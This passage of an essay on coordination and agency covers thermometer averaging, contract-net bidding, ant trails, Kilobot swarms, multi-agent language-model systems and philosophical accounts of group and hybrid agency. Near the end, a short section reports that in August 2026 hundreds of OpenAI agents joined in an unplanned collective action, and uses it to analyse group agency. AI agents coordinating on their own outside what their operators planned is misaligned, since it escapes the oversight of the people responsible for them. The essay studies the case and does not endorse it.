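The thermometers can also settle on the wrong number. If the message from the last thermometer to the middle one gets lost at the first step, the middle estimate becomes 19.4 instead of 20.9, the sum drops to 61.5, and they settle on 20.5°. A stuck thermometer causes a larger error. If the last one keeps reporting 25° and never adjusts, the other two drift up until they also reach 25°. The broken thermometer then determines the result for all of them, so a system that is decentralised by design can still depend heavily on one unit.

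### Bidding for a delivery

Averaging helps units that need to agree on a number, but a fleet of robots usually needs to divide up work. In 1980 the computer scientist Reid Smith published a method for this, the contract net protocol, modelled on the way companies put work out to tender. Suppose robot M receives a request to have a 15 kg box taken from a shelf to a loading door.

1. M announces the task to the other robots. The announcement describes the job and specifies who may bid (robots that can carry 15 kg), what a bid must contain (the expected delivery time) and when bidding closes.
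2. The robots that can do the job bid. Robot A is 40 metres away with nothing to carry and offers 90 seconds. Robot B is only 10 metres away but has to finish another delivery, so it offers 150. Robot C can carry only 10 kg and does not bid.
3. M awards the contract to A.
4. A delivers the box and reports that it has done so. If no report arrives, M can announce the task again.

Each bidder works out its own bid from its position and current load, so M only has to compare the bids and doesn't need a map of the fleet. M is the manager for this job only. B may manage the next one, and A could invite bids for part of its own contract, for instance if the box has to go up to a floor that A cannot reach.

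However, awarding tasks one at a time can be wasteful. Suppose A is 10 metres from one box and 12 from another, while B is 15 metres from the first and 60 from the second. If the first box comes up first, A wins it and B has to fetch the second, so they travel a total of 70 metres to reach the boxes. Swapping boxes would reduce the total to 27 metres. A dispatcher that knew all four distances could find this better division immediately.

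Bids also have to be accurate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version for language-model agents in which each bid is the model's own estimate of how well it can do the task. Models often overestimate their abilities, so the guide recommends that bids also reflect the agent's success rate on similar tasks. In his 2002 paper, Rammert mentions software agents that keep such records of one another and stop cooperating with those that let them down. He compares their behaviour to negotiation in an organisation.

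### Marks left in the environment

The thermometers and the bidding robots send each other messages. Ants can coordinate without messages, because each ant changes the ground that later ants walk on. The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the word "stigmergy" for this in 1959, while studying how termites rebuild their nests. A termite's work changes the nest, which prompts the next termite's work.

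Many ants lay a chemical trail as they walk and tend to follow the stronger of two trails. Deneubourg and colleagues (1990) let Argentine ants choose between two branches of a bridge and found that the probability of taking the left branch was roughly

(20 + L)²/[(20 + L)² + (20 + R)²]

where L and R are the numbers of ants that have already taken the left and right branches. The first ant chooses at random. If 40 ants have gone left and 20 right, the next goes left with a probability of 3,600/5,200, or 69%. At 80 against 20, the probability is 86%. The squares make the preference grow faster than the traffic, so even on two equal branches almost all the ants end up on one of them. If one branch is shorter, the ants that happen to take it get back sooner, its trail builds up first, and the colony usually settles on it, although no ant has compared the two lengths.

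Ants form trails through positive feedback, which can also preserve a bad choice. When experimenters added a short branch only after a trail had formed on a long one, most ants kept to the long one. The pheromone evaporates too slowly for the colony to switch.

Robots can use stigmergy without chemicals. In an experiment by Beckers, Holland and Deneubourg (1994), a few small robots drove around an arena with 81 pucks scattered over the floor. Each robot pushed along any pucks it ran into. When it was pushing three or more, the resistance triggered a switch, and the robot backed away and set off in a random direction, leaving the pucks behind. The robots could not communicate or remember where they had been. A robot that ran into a heap added its pucks to it, while small heaps easily lost pucks to passing robots. Eventually all the pucks were in one heap, although nothing in the robots' rule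 specified a heap or its location.

### A thousand robots in the shape of a star

In *Programmable self-assembly in a thousand-robot swarm* (2014), Rubenstein, Cornejo and Nagpal tested whether self-coordination still works with very large numbers of robots. They used 1,024 Kilobots, cheap robots about three centimetres across that move by vibrating on stiff legs. A Kilobot can exchange infrared signals only with others within about ten centimetres, and it uses the brightness of a neighbour's signal to estimate the distance between them.

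The robots started packed together on a table, all with the same program and the same picture of the target shape. The experimenters placed four seed robots next to the group to mark where the shape should begin. The seed had the number zero, and each remaining robot took a number one higher than the lowest among its neighbours, so its number was roughly its distance from the seed, counted in robots. The robots with the highest numbers, on the outer edge, moved first, following the edge of the group.

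A moving robot calculated its position from its distances to stopped neighbours whose positions were known. Once inside the target shape, it kept moving until it was about to leave the shape or reached a stopped robot. It then stopped and served as a reference point for the robots that followed. The swarm formed a star, a letter K and a wrench, each in about twelve hours.

The swarm worked in a decentralised way. No robot had a view of the whole swarm, and the robots determined among themselves which arm of the star each would join. But its preparation was centralised. A person gave the robots the star shape and placed the seeds where the coordinates began, and an overhead transmitter loaded the program. Miehling and colleagues claim that interaction between simple AI agents can give a whole system a kind of collective agency, but one can explain how the star forms without deciding whether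 the swarm is an agent.

### How language-model agents work together

Much recent work on coordination concerns groups of language-model agents, each with its own tools and its own record of the work so far. According to *InconLens* (2026), a paper on diagnosing faults in such groups, developers usually choose one of four arrangements: a hierarchy, a central orchestrator, a decentralised group, or a shared pool of messages. The orchestrator, also a language model, splits the user's request into subtasks, assigns them to other agents, monitors their progress and decides whether to continue, change the plan or stop. *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026) reports that most groups rely on central orchestration and a predefined workflow.

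These groups are organised like the warehouse with a dispatcher. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* points out that they are fairly easy to debug, because a developer can inspect the orchestrator's decisions in one place. But all the information also has to pass through the orchestrator. In the experiments of *Dynamic Attentional Context Scoping* (2026), an orchestrator steered its agents correctly 60% of the time when it had three agents and only 21% of the time when it had ten, because material about the other agents interfered. The paper's remedy lets the orchestrator concentrate on one agent at a time, with short summaries of the rest.

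A group without an orchestrator does not necessarily coordinate itself. In what Kim and colleagues call an independent system, several agents work on a task separately and a final step joins their answers. No agent directs the others, but they don't coordinate, because they exchange nothing. In their decentralised system, the agents debate over a set number of rounds, each reading all the others' answers and revising its own. This is a little like the thermometers' averaging, with arguments in place of temperatures, but each agent has to exchange messages with every other one. Three agents exchange 6 messages a round and ten exchange 90, and no agent can start the next round until the slowest has finished.

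Mao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context*, built DeLM, a system that uses neither an orchestrator nor rounds. Its agents, which mostly write software, share a queue of tasks and a log. When an agent claims an open task, the queue prevents the others from claiming it. Agents record useful findings and failed approaches in short log entries. Nobody can change an old entry, so an agent that discovers a mistake adds a correction below. Agents read the log before starting a new part of the problem and again before submitting a solution.

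In one run, four agents had to design an optical device, and two of them began adjusting the widths and positions of the same ports. One then read in the log that the other had claimed this job, ended its search and went back to the material pattern. With an orchestrator, the overlap might have gone unnoticed until both agents reported back.

DeLM works more like an ant trail than a contract net, because its agents respond to entries in a shared log instead of addressing one another. It is a good example of a self-coordinating group, although its communication is less local than that of Kilobots because every agent can read the whole log. The first agent to start proposes how to divide the work.

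### Whether groups do better without an orchestrator

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of group on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave every arrangement the same tools, instructions and total budget of steps, so an agent in a group had fewer steps than an agent working alone. On five of the sets, success rates changed as follows relative to the single agent.

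| Task | Orchestrator | Debate | No exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +80.8% | +74.5% | +57% |
| Web research | +0.2% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | −1.2% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | −3.1% | −5.4% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −50.3% | −41.5% | −70.0% |

On the remaining set, command-line tasks, the orchestrator lowered the success rate by 19.2%. Across all six sets and all four kinds of group, the average change was −0.3%.

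The kind of task mattered much more than the choice between an orchestrator and debate. A financial question divides naturally because one agent can read a company's filings while another follows the news. The Minecraft tasks do not divide this way. To craft a wall, an agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts. The orchestrated group assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft. Only the third job was necessary, but the group spent much of its budget on messages about the other two.

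One argument for an orchestrator is that it catches errors before they spread. Kim and colleagues measured the extra work that coordination failures caused and found a factor of 4.4 with an orchestrator, 7.8 when agents debated and 17.2 when they exchanged nothing. However, error rates on the tasks themselves were only 1.1 to 1.3 times those of a single agent, and the measure of extra work did not significantly predict performance once they controlled for other features of the groups.

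They also concluded that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Later results make this look less like a general rule. Mao and colleagues tested DeLM on ten long command-line tasks with Claude Opus 5.5. A single agent succeeded 81.7% of the time and took 131 minutes on average. An orchestrator with subagents succeeded 80% of the time and took 139 minutes. Two DeLM agents succeeded 93.3% of the time in 65 minutes, and cost slightly less per task than the single agent. When Mao and colleagues hid each agent's current work from its partner, two agents became slower than one.

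These tests are small, with ten tasks and three runs, and Mao and colleagues chose tasks that take a long time. Some of the differences also have little to do with who directs whom. On a second set of ten tasks, adding subagents to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, reduced its success rate from 71.7% to 50%, but many of the failures happened because the program shut down after waiting ten minutes for its subagents. A longer time limit might have removed part of DeLM's advantage. Using four DeLM agents instead of two also lowered success on the command-line tasks, to 89.2%. Mao and colleagues attribute this to a greater risk that the parts do not fit together and that one defective part ends up in several solutions.

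In *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested five agents, all running the same model, in fifteen settings that ranged from central planning to self-organisation. At one extreme, a central planner handled the whole request. At the other, the agents passed the request among themselves, and each decided whether to do the work, split it or forward it. In the intermediate settings, a coordinator split the request into pieces and sent each piece to the planner or to the self-organising agents with a set probability.

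No setting was best everywhere. On BBH, a collection of reasoning problems, the self-organising agents got 95.3% right and the central planner only 21.7%. On another benchmark, SMFR, the agents got 4.2% right and the planner 24.3%. In five of the six cases, some intermediate setting did better than both extremes, but Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show that mixing central and local control causes the improvement. On BBH, accuracy jumped from 21.7% to 75% at a setting where only about one piece in 5,000 went to the self-organising agents. Almost all the work still went to the planner, so the gain must have come from something else that changed between these settings, most likely cutting the problem into pieces. The intermediate settings also aren't self-coordinating as a whole, because a coordinator divides the work and assembles the answer.

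### Hierarchy and framed interactivity

Rammert distinguishes two ways of combining many activities into one. In a hierarchy, specialised parts carry out fixed steps in sequence. The parts are tightly coupled, so a change or failure in one immediately affects the next, and they follow general rules set in advance. In what he calls framed interactivity, units work in parallel and are loosely coupled, so one can fail or change its plans without stopping the rest. Their rules are situated, meaning that what a unit does depends on its circumstances. The interactivity is "framed" because the units organise themselves only within limits that somebody has set.

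The bottling line is a hierarchy in this sense, even though no machine on it gives orders. DeLM is a good example of framed interactivity. Its agents decide what to work on within a frame that consists of the queue, the log and the rule that only one agent may claim each task.

Averaging among thermometers combines features of both descriptions. No thermometer is in charge and all of them work in parallel, but they follow one fixed rule in every situation, and a single stuck thermometer spoils the result for the whole group. A system without a controller can therefore still have the fixed rules and tight coupling that Rammert associates with hierarchy. The contract net is also a mixture. Its sequence of announcement, bid, award and report never changes, but the choice of robot depends on where the robots are and what they are carrying.

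In 2008 Rammert expected hierarchy to work best with fixed inputs, routine processes and a stable environment, and "framed interactivity" to work best where these change. This is plausible for organisations such as factories and research departments, on which he based it. But the results of Kim and colleagues suggest that a designer first has to ask whether the task needs several units at all, a question Rammert leaves out. Crafting a wall in Minecraft is a highly fixed and sequential task, yet on such tasks the groups with an orchestrator did worse than the groups that debated, and a single agent did better than both.

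Rammert also expected the looser arrangement to be more robust, and possibly safer, because rigid systems make unforeseen accidents more likely. A swarm that keeps working when a robot fails supports the claim about robustness. But errors can still spread through a loosely coupled system if its units rely on one another's results, as the DeLM agents do when they copy a defective part.

Rammert's main human example comes from the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins's study of a navigation team that brought a warship into San Diego harbour after some of its equipment had failed. Some of the crew took bearings, and others plotted lines or corrected the figures. They adapted to one another by trial and error until they had a working routine that no one had planned. In the 2002 paper, Rammert also uses a ship's chain of command as his model of hierarchy. The two examples are compatible because the same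 group can be hierarchical for one purpose and self-coordinating for another, as when a crew keeps its ranks while reorganising its calculations. The crew also worked out some of its own rules, since the division of labour it settled on was new, whereas the Kilobots could decide which of them went where but could not change the rules for deciding.

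## Whether a self-coordinating system is one agent, many or none

People naturally say that the swarm of Kilobots built the star, as if the swarm were one agent. They could also say that 1,024 small agents built it together, or that there was no agent, only a program running on 1,024 devices. People who prefer different descriptions can still agree about every movement the robots made.

They disagree about whether coordination produces agency. The argument that it does goes roughly like this:

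1. Self-coordination gives a system behaviour that nobody told any of its parts to produce.
2. This behaviour is more flexible, and more clearly directed to a result, than the behaviour of the parts.
3. The more flexible and directed a system's behaviour is, the more of an agent it is.
4. Therefore, a self-coordinating system is more of an agent than its parts.

Rammert does not argue in this way himself, but his scale invites the argument by putting co-operative systems at the top.

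### Thermometers, ants and trading robots

The three greenhouse thermometers, which started at 18°, 20° and 25° and settled on 21°, satisfy the first premise only weakly. Nobody gave any of them the number 21, but the engineer chose the averaging rule because it leads to the average.

The thermometers are also directed only toward agreement, which they reach reliably. They do not correct an error in the value they agree on. Suppose that after the first step, when the estimates are 18.6, 20.9 and 23.5, someone adds 3 to the middle one. The sum is now 66 instead of 63, so the thermometers settle on 22°, and nothing brings them back to 21°.

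The thermometers as a group also don't choose anything as they converge. The same equation describes heat flowing through an insulated metal bar. If the bar has three equal sections at 18°, 20° and 25°, heat flows between neighbouring sections in proportion to their difference in temperature, until the whole bar is at 21°. If convergence alone made the thermometers more of an agent together than singly, the same would be true of the bar.

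When an ant colony can cross a bridge by either of two branches, its trail usually ends up on the shorter one, though nobody designed the trail. But once a trail is established, the colony mostly keeps to it even if a shorter branch opens, whereas a single ant can turn round at once. The colony is better at finding short routes and worse at changing course, so whether it is more of an agent than a single ant depends on which of these abilities one counts.

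*Artificiality in Social Sciences* describes two traditions in the design of such systems. One combines a few complex agents to pool their expertise, while the other, modelled on insect societies, aims for intelligent behaviour from many simple agents. The argument from coordination is most tempting in the insect tradition, where the group does things that seem far beyond any single member. With complex agents, it is harder to tell what the group adds to its members' own abilities.

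When the two robots bid for boxes, robot A won the nearer one and travelled 10 metres, while B had to travel 60 metres for the other, making 70 metres in total. Suppose the robots may now trade jobs and pay each other in credits, and that each values a credit as much as a metre saved. If they swap, A travels 12 metres, which is 2 more than before, and B travels 15, which is 45 fewer. Any payment from B to A between 2 and 45 credits therefore leaves both better off. They swap, and the total falls to 27 metres, although neither robot was trying to reduce the total.

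The robots' behaviour is flexible and leads to a good result that nobody specified, but what each robot stood to gain explains it completely. If the robots are agents, the obvious description is that two agents made a deal, and most people would not say that a buyer and a seller become a third agent when they agree on a price. The third premise is flawed because it does not distinguish the group's flexibility from that of its members.

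### What a group needs to be an agent

In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit asked when an organised group is an agent in its own right. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, builds on their definition of an agent. Under this definition, an agent has representational states, which encode how things are, and motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be, and it can act on its surroundings based on both.

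This standard is easy to meet. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) uses a simple robot as its standard example and says that many AI systems seem to qualify. Even a thermostat arguably does, with its reading as the representation and its set point as the motivation. A group has more difficulty qualifying because these states have to belong to the group itself.

The trading robots do not meet this requirement. Each records its own distances, but nothing in the system records the total or acts to reduce it. List similarly argues that when workers strike or villagers cooperate to provide something they all need, the individuals remain the agents, even if they share intentions and achieve something together.

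The thermometers' agreed estimate could count as a representation held by the group, but the group has no goal. If an engineer connects the thermometers to a heater with a set point, the whole system meets the conditions, though only as a thermostat with a single thermometer would. The ant colony's chemical trail is a record that belongs to no particular ant, but it is hard to say what in the colony encodes a goal.

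DeLM, the group of language-model agents that share a log and a queue of tasks, is a stronger candidate. The log records what the group has found out, and the queue lists the remaining tasks. The agents act on both, and if one agent drops out, another can continue from the same record.

List thinks that some groups really are agents. His argument starts from the social sciences, where economists explain what firms do by treating them as rational agents that maximise profit, and scholars of international relations have treated the United States and the Soviet Union as rational agents too. A profit-maximising firm may even fit the model of the self-interested rational agent better than any human does. If we cannot explain something's behaviour without attributing a property to it, we have a provisional reason to believe it has that property, just as physicists have a reason to believe in gravity.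 So we have a provisional reason to believe that firms and states are agents.

The argument does not support treating the Kilobots as one agent, because an engineer who has their program can explain how they form the star without attributing a goal to the swarm. Groups of language-model agents are harder to judge. A developer can store every message and parameter and still be unable to predict from them what the group will do next. Attributing goals to the group may then be the only usable way to explain its behavior. But it would be strange if the group stopped being an agent as soon as somebody built a computer fast enough to make that explanation unnecessary.

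List can avoid this result because he distinguishes being an agent from being interpretable as one. Daniel Dennett counts anything as an agent if treating it as one lets us predict its behaviour usefully and extensively. List regards successful prediction only as evidence that the three conditions hold.

### Three computers vote on whether to brake

A group's judgements can be inconsistent even if every member is consistent. Suppose three computers on a driverless train vote on whether to brake. All three follow the same rule: brake now if and only if something is on the track and the rails are slippery. On dry rails, the train can wait for a clearer image. The computers' sensors differ, so their judgements do too.

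| | Something on the track | Rails slippery | Brake now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Computer B | Yes | No | No |
| Computer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each computer applies the rule correctly. But by majority vote, the group judges that something is on the track, that the rails are slippery and that the train should not brake, which contradicts the rule that all three accept. A group that decides every question by majority vote therefore cannot always act on its judgements as an agent would.

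The engineers can remove the contradiction by having the computers vote only on the two conditions and deriving the decision from the results. The train then brakes, although two of the three computers concluded that it should not. If the computers instead vote only on braking, the train carries on, and the group has no judgement about the track or the rails to explain why.

Deriving the decision from the conditions can even produce a decision that none of the computers reached. Suppose the rule also requires that the train is going fast. A's readings meet all the conditions but the third, B's all but the second, and C's all but the first. Each condition has a two-to-one majority, so the train brakes, although each computer's own result was not to brake.

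List uses formal results of this kind to argue that a group's attitudes can depend entirely on its members' attitudes without being a simple summary of them. The group's position on one question may depend on what its members think about several others. In the last example, nobody could predict the braking by counting how many computers were in favour.

This does not yet make the three computers one agent. Their judgements and the voting rule explain the braking completely, and the engineers chose the rule. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) reports the sceptical view that collectives may have "aggregated" but never "conglomerated" agency. On this view, a group has only the combined agency of its members and none of its own. If combining means adding up the members' decisions, the vote is a problem for this view, because no computer decided to brake. The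 sceptic can avoid the problem by letting combining include any procedure, but then it is less clear what the sceptic is denying.

### Predicting a group as if it were one agent

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, count a group as a collective agent when one can successfully predict its behaviour by treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed. They set aside the question of where the group's beliefs and goals are located. Their mathematical test is whether a simple model with one agent faithfully captures a detailed model with several.

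Their example is an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts how much reward each will bring. Suppose a delivery robot can go through a corridor for a reward of 3 or across a yard for a reward of 5, and the critic has learned both numbers. The actor picks the yard because its predicted reward is higher. Then snow reduces the yard's reward to 1. After the next trip across the yard, the critic lowers its prediction to 1, and the actor switches to the corridor. The actor aims at high predictions and the critic at accurate ones. Neither aims at the reward itself, but the pair behaves like a single agent that does.

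A test based on prediction can easily count too many things as agents. One can treat a stone as an agent that is equally satisfied with every outcome, and nothing the stone does will prove this wrong. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore distinguish non-trivial agents, whose way of acting changes with their circumstances. They also show that whether a group is an agent can depend on the definition of rationality. They don't claim that agency consists only of rational, goal-driven behaviour.

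On this approach, the two trading robots may be one agent. If they swap jobs whenever a swap saves distance, we can predict how they will divide the work by assuming that the team wants to minimize the total distance. Jørgensen and colleagues mention a market of buyers and sellers as something we might credit with collective agency, even though its members want different things. By List's conditions, the robots are still two agents, because nothing in the system encodes the team's supposed goal.

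The better answer depends partly on one's purpose. Someone planning the day's deliveries only needs to know that the total distance will be low. But an engineer who wants the team to save time instead of distance will have to reprogram each robot, because there is no team goal to change. In DeLM, someone can redirect the whole group by changing the queue. That seems a good reason to say that DeLM has a goal as a group and that the trading robots only behave as if they had one.

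### Companies and machines as artificial agents

List (2021) mainly aims to compare group agents with artificial ones. He suggests that a company is a special case of artificial intelligence whose hardware is people and procedures instead of electronics. Both companies and AI systems take in information from different sources, combine it and revise their beliefs, and both have to be reasonably consistent as a whole to work well.

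A company cannot do anything unless some of its members do something, and its attitudes depend on theirs. The people who design or operate an AI system, by contrast, only influence it causally, and once it is running it may need little or no human participation. List compares designers to parents, who help to make their children what they are but do not take part in everything the children do as adults.

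A company made up only of AI agents would combine these two relations. Its actions would consist of what its AI members did, while people would stand outside it as designers and owners. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) considers the possibility that advanced AI agents will form such companies, with representations and motivations distinct from those of their members. Developers might build these companies on purpose, or the companies might emerge from a market in AI services. Emergence is more troubling because nobody would have decided the group's goals. But a market by itself gives little reason to expect group agents in List's sense, as the trading robots show. The members would also need something like a shared record or a decision procedure to combine their judgements coherently.

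### Who flies the Airbus to Tenerife?

The groups discussed so far have consisted of either people or machines. Rammert thinks this separation is a mistake for much of what happens in a technological society. He asks who or what is acting when an Airbus flies tourists to Tenerife, and lists possible answers, each posed as a question.

| People | Machines | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot and co-pilot | Engines, elevators and rudders | Autopilot and navigation software |
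| Crew member at the radio | Radio set | Codes for messages |
| Controller on the ground | Radar | Radar monitoring |
| Travel agency | Booking machine | Program that reserves seats |
| Airline | Aircraft technology | Research and development plans |
| Aviation industry | Air traffic system | Plans for infrastructure |

A flight has several possible agents. The pilot is the most obvious, because the pilot knows the destination, can intervene and commands the aircraft. Accidents have shown that a flight can also depend on what the pilot and co-pilot, or the pilot and the flight controller, say to each other. This suggests that the crew, or the crew together with the people on the ground, is acting. But none of these people decided that there would be a flight. The airline chose the route and departure time, and it needed more than 200 paying passengers.

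Rammert thinks that attributing agency to an engine or a rudder explains little, although he grants the engineer's point that no pilot can fly without them. He sees a qualitative change when programs take over planning and control. For most of the flight, the autopilot measures and corrects height, speed and direction, and the automatic landing system sometimes limits what the pilot can do.

Rammert concludes that the unit of action is the hybrid constellation of people, machines and programs. The important factors are how they divide the activities, how they connect and what level of agency each has in the situation. He recommends the concept only for constellations with advanced technology, so a carpenter with a hammer does not count as a hybrid.

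He thinks we name a single actor because we pick one act out of a stream of acts and leave out the rest. For example, we credit Descartes with "I think, therefore I am", although he had read and corresponded with other thinkers, and the sentence became famous because printers copied it and professors taught it. Crediting one author makes the story easier to teach. The example is persuasive about how an idea spreads, but it doesn't show that the printers helped to think of it.

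Rammert takes much of his model from Edwin Hutchins's work on navigation. Hutchins objected that cognitive scientists modelled thinking on one person solving a problem alone. He studied a warship crew in San Diego and Polynesian sailors who crossed the Pacific without sophisticated instruments. A crew like the warship's finds its position by measuring angles to landmarks, called bearings. One bearing places the ship somewhere on a line, and a bearing to a second landmark gives another line that crosses the first at the ship's position. The person measuring the angles may not see the chart, and the person at the chart may not see the landmarks. The crew therefore works out the position jointly, and no member could have read it off alone.

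Rammert also counts the instruments, the printed tables, and even the sun and the currents as participants. The crew relies on all of these, but in very different ways. The person at the chart can ask for another bearing if he notices that one must be wrong, whereas the sun does nothing about a bad measurement. The sun participates only in the weak sense that anything with an effect does. Rammert criticises Latour's use of this sense because it hides such differences.

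### Many places of agency or one collective agent

Rammert says we can call the hybrid constellation a "collective agency", and asks why we should not treat it as a particular kind of collective actor. This wording suggests that the whole constellation is one agent. His analysis supports the weaker conclusion that agency is distributed over many places and that anyone who studies only the pilot will not understand the flight.

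Agency is distributed if several participants each do part of what brings about a result. They form one collective agent only if the whole also acts on something like beliefs and goals. An airline plausibly meets both descriptions, since it divides its work among thousands of employees and has a timetable, a budget and a procedure for deciding whether to keep flying a route.

The constellation behind the flight does not obviously have a goal of its own. The passengers want to get to the beach, the airline wants to make money, and the flight controller wants to keep aircraft apart. Their activities fit together well enough for the plane to arrive, much as the robots' trades reduced the total distance. It is also hard to say where the constellation ends. Rammert's list includes the aviation industry and its plans, and one could add the oil refinery and the school where the pilot learned physics.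 A researcher can draw the boundary wherever it helps to explain the flight, but an agent should have a boundary that does not depend on the researcher's interests.

The navigation crew is a better candidate for a collective agent. It has a destination, a chart that represents the ship's position, and the ability to change course when the two do not match. An instrument such as the chart can be part of this agent without being an agent itself. Hybrid constellations may therefore sometimes be collective agents, but being hybrid is not sufficient.

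### Whether distribution hides the people in charge

A critic of distributed agency will say that it lets people avoid responsibility. A company whose software has done harm can say that the harm came from a complex interaction of users, programs and data. This may be true, but the company also wrote the program, decided to sell it and could have switched it off.

*Inside the Politics of Technology* (Harbers, 2005) opens with a case that appears to support this worry. A few minutes after taking off from a Dutch air base, an F-16 got into trouble, turned back and crashed in a residential area of Hengelo. The pilot ejected and nobody was hurt. People wondered whether the cause was the engine, the fuel, a bird, the pilot's sharp turn, or the ground radar, which was out of order that morning for maintenance. The pilot, the control tower and the maintenance staff cleared themselves one after another.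 A year later, an official report found that a small metal pin had snapped and set off a chain reaction that wrecked the engine. The manufacturer ended up with the blame, but it remained unclear whether the fault lay in production or design.

With so many participants, each group could blame another. But Harbers points out that they did this by insisting on a sharp line between human error and technical failure. A defender of the hybrid constellation can therefore answer that the line itself helped people escape blame. If a snapped pin counts as purely technical, nobody has to ask who designed it, made it or should have inspected it.

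Rammert replies that one has to examine case by case who controls what, because the user of advanced technology is neither the master of the machine nor the slave of the system. His list for the Airbus includes the airline and the industry as well as the pilot, and so brings in more people than the usual answer does.

This is a fair answer to the charge that his concept leaves people out. But the remark about mastery concerns users, while the critic is worried about designers and owners. And naming both the airline and the booking machine does not show how much more power the airline has. List examines a case more usefully by asking who knowingly carried out the action, who authorised it and who designed the system. For the flight, these are mainly the crew, the airline and the aircraft's manufacturer. One can ask these questions without first settling whether the whole constellation is an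 agent, and the answers bear on the separate matter of who is responsible for a joint action.

### Hundreds of agents in August 2026

In August 2026, investigators reported that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had joined in a collective action nobody had planned. This fits the first premise of the argument from coordination very well but doesn't settle whether there was one agent, many or none.

The case for "none" depends on the definition of an agent, not on how the agents coordinated. If only beings with needs can have purposes, as Hans Jonas held, then neither the group nor any of its hundreds of members was an agent. Under a less demanding definition, in which an agent adapts its actions to reach an objective, each member probably qualified separately.

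A common record of goals would be evidence that the hundreds of agents also formed one agent, if they consulted it and changing it redirected all of them. So would a procedure that settled disagreements and bound the losing side. Their number and shared aim are not enough, because strikers can also pursue the same result in large numbers. Similar behaviour would be even weaker evidence if the agents ran copies of the same model, since copies can act alike without influencing one another. Jørgensen and colleagues would ask whether a single goal for the whole group predicts its behaviour better than separate goals for its members do. Without such evidence, "many agents" is the safest of the three descriptions, because the word "joined" already implies separate agents.

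## Whether agency has degrees or a threshold

Rammert's five-level scale treats agency as something that comes in degrees, like height, because each level is supposed to have more of it than the one below. Being prime, by contrast, is all or nothing, since no prime number is more prime than another. Someone could accept everything Rammert says about how the machines differ and still think agency is all or nothing, so that either none of the machines has it or all of them do.

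### Only people, or anything that makes a difference

On the threshold view, which the standard philosophical account of action implies, only beings with intentions act. Fritz, Brandt and colleagues, in *Moral agency without responsibility?*, defend a strict version that reserves the word "agent" for humans. They point to how people explain an open window. If a woman opened it, we mention her purpose, such as airing the room, but if a gust of wind blew it open, we mention the gust and do not ask what the wind was trying to do. On this view, "the thermostat is trying to warm the room" is at best a metaphor. Taken literally, it is a category mistake, because it applies "trying" to the wrong kind of thing.

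Philosophers disagree about whether one could translate the woman's purpose into a description of her nerve cells and muscles without loss. Fritz and colleagues call those who think so naturalists and their opponents teleologists. The threshold view is compatible with naturalism, since there can be a line between systems that have intentions and systems that don't even if intentions are a kind of physical state. But if they are, a machine with the right states would act as literally as a person does, and engineers might one day build one.

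Bruno Latour, whose actor-network theory treats people and things alike, rejects the threshold altogether. One of his examples is the mechanical door-closer. Schrape (2025) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Social Action* that porters shut the doors of public buildings until mechanical closers became common in the late nineteenth century and saved the cost of their wages. The closers also changed how visitors behaved, since they now had to time their entry to get through before the door shut. Latour defines an actor as "any thing that does modify a state of affairs by making a difference", so the door-closer is an actor just as the porter was.

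This flat view helps a researcher notice things that an account limited to people would leave out, such as why the visitors hurry. But, as with the hammer and the carpenter, it leaves out differences between people and things. The porter can hold the door longer if a visitor with a pram asks, but a simple spring cannot. Schrape concludes that attributing agency to technology so broadly is only partly fruitful.

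In *Reconsidering Agency in the Age of AI*, Schreiber (2024) tries to keep Latour's focus on effects without treating every cause as an agent. He argues that an agent must be the author of its effects, meaning both their cause and their occasion. An author need not be a person or intend anything, and can even be a process or structure. This makes it hard to see why an avalanche is not the author of the damage it does, so the proposal still needs a test that separates impersonal authors from ordinary causes.

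### Causality, contingency and intentionality

Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer object that both views settle by definition what researchers ought to find out. If only people can act, researchers cannot discover that a machine does, and if everything acts in the same sense, they cannot discover how machines differ from people. Their own gradual view, published in 2002, distinguishes three levels of agency based on the work of the British sociologist Anthony Giddens.

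Giddens holds that people who act make a difference to what would otherwise have happened, could have acted differently at any point, and can usually explain what they did if asked. He regards these three features as aspects of a single concept. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer turn them into separate levels, and admit that this goes against his intention. They point out that Giddens also denies that all action is intentional, which is hard to reconcile with building all three into one concept. The difficulty disappears if some situations call for only one or two of them.

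| Level | What it requires | Lowest degree | Highest degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causality | Behaviour that changes something | A brief disturbance | A lasting change in how people act |
| Contingency | Also the ability to act otherwise | Choosing among a few given options | Generating new options |
| Intentionality | Also the use of terms such as "belief" and "wish" to control or interpret the behaviour | Others ascribe a simple disposition | Complex beliefs and intentions guide the behaviour |

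At the level of causality, the degree of agency depends on how long the change lasts and how hard it is to reverse. Someone who shouts at a passing car may slow it for a second, while a speed bump slows every car for years. The speed bump can therefore have more agency of this kind than a person.

Contingency has two sides. One is the ability to cope with new circumstances. Ticket machines that nobody had yet converted to the euro lacked this ability and rejected the new money. The other is the ability to vary one's behaviour so that others cannot easily predict it. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer mention the shooting game Counter-Strike, whose players found it hard to tell whether an opponent was a person or a program. They place officials who follow formal procedures at the low end of this level, together with software made of if-else rules, and programs that learn nearer the top.

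They accept that, on the level of intentionality, a chess program has no will to win in the traditional sense, although people can interpret its moves as if it had one. They think belief-desire-intention programs, such as the one that books a trip, are different because terms like "belief" and "intention" define what their algorithms do.

The model also includes a rule for choosing the level. If people judge human behaviour in some situation only by its effects, they should not require more of a machine in the same situation.

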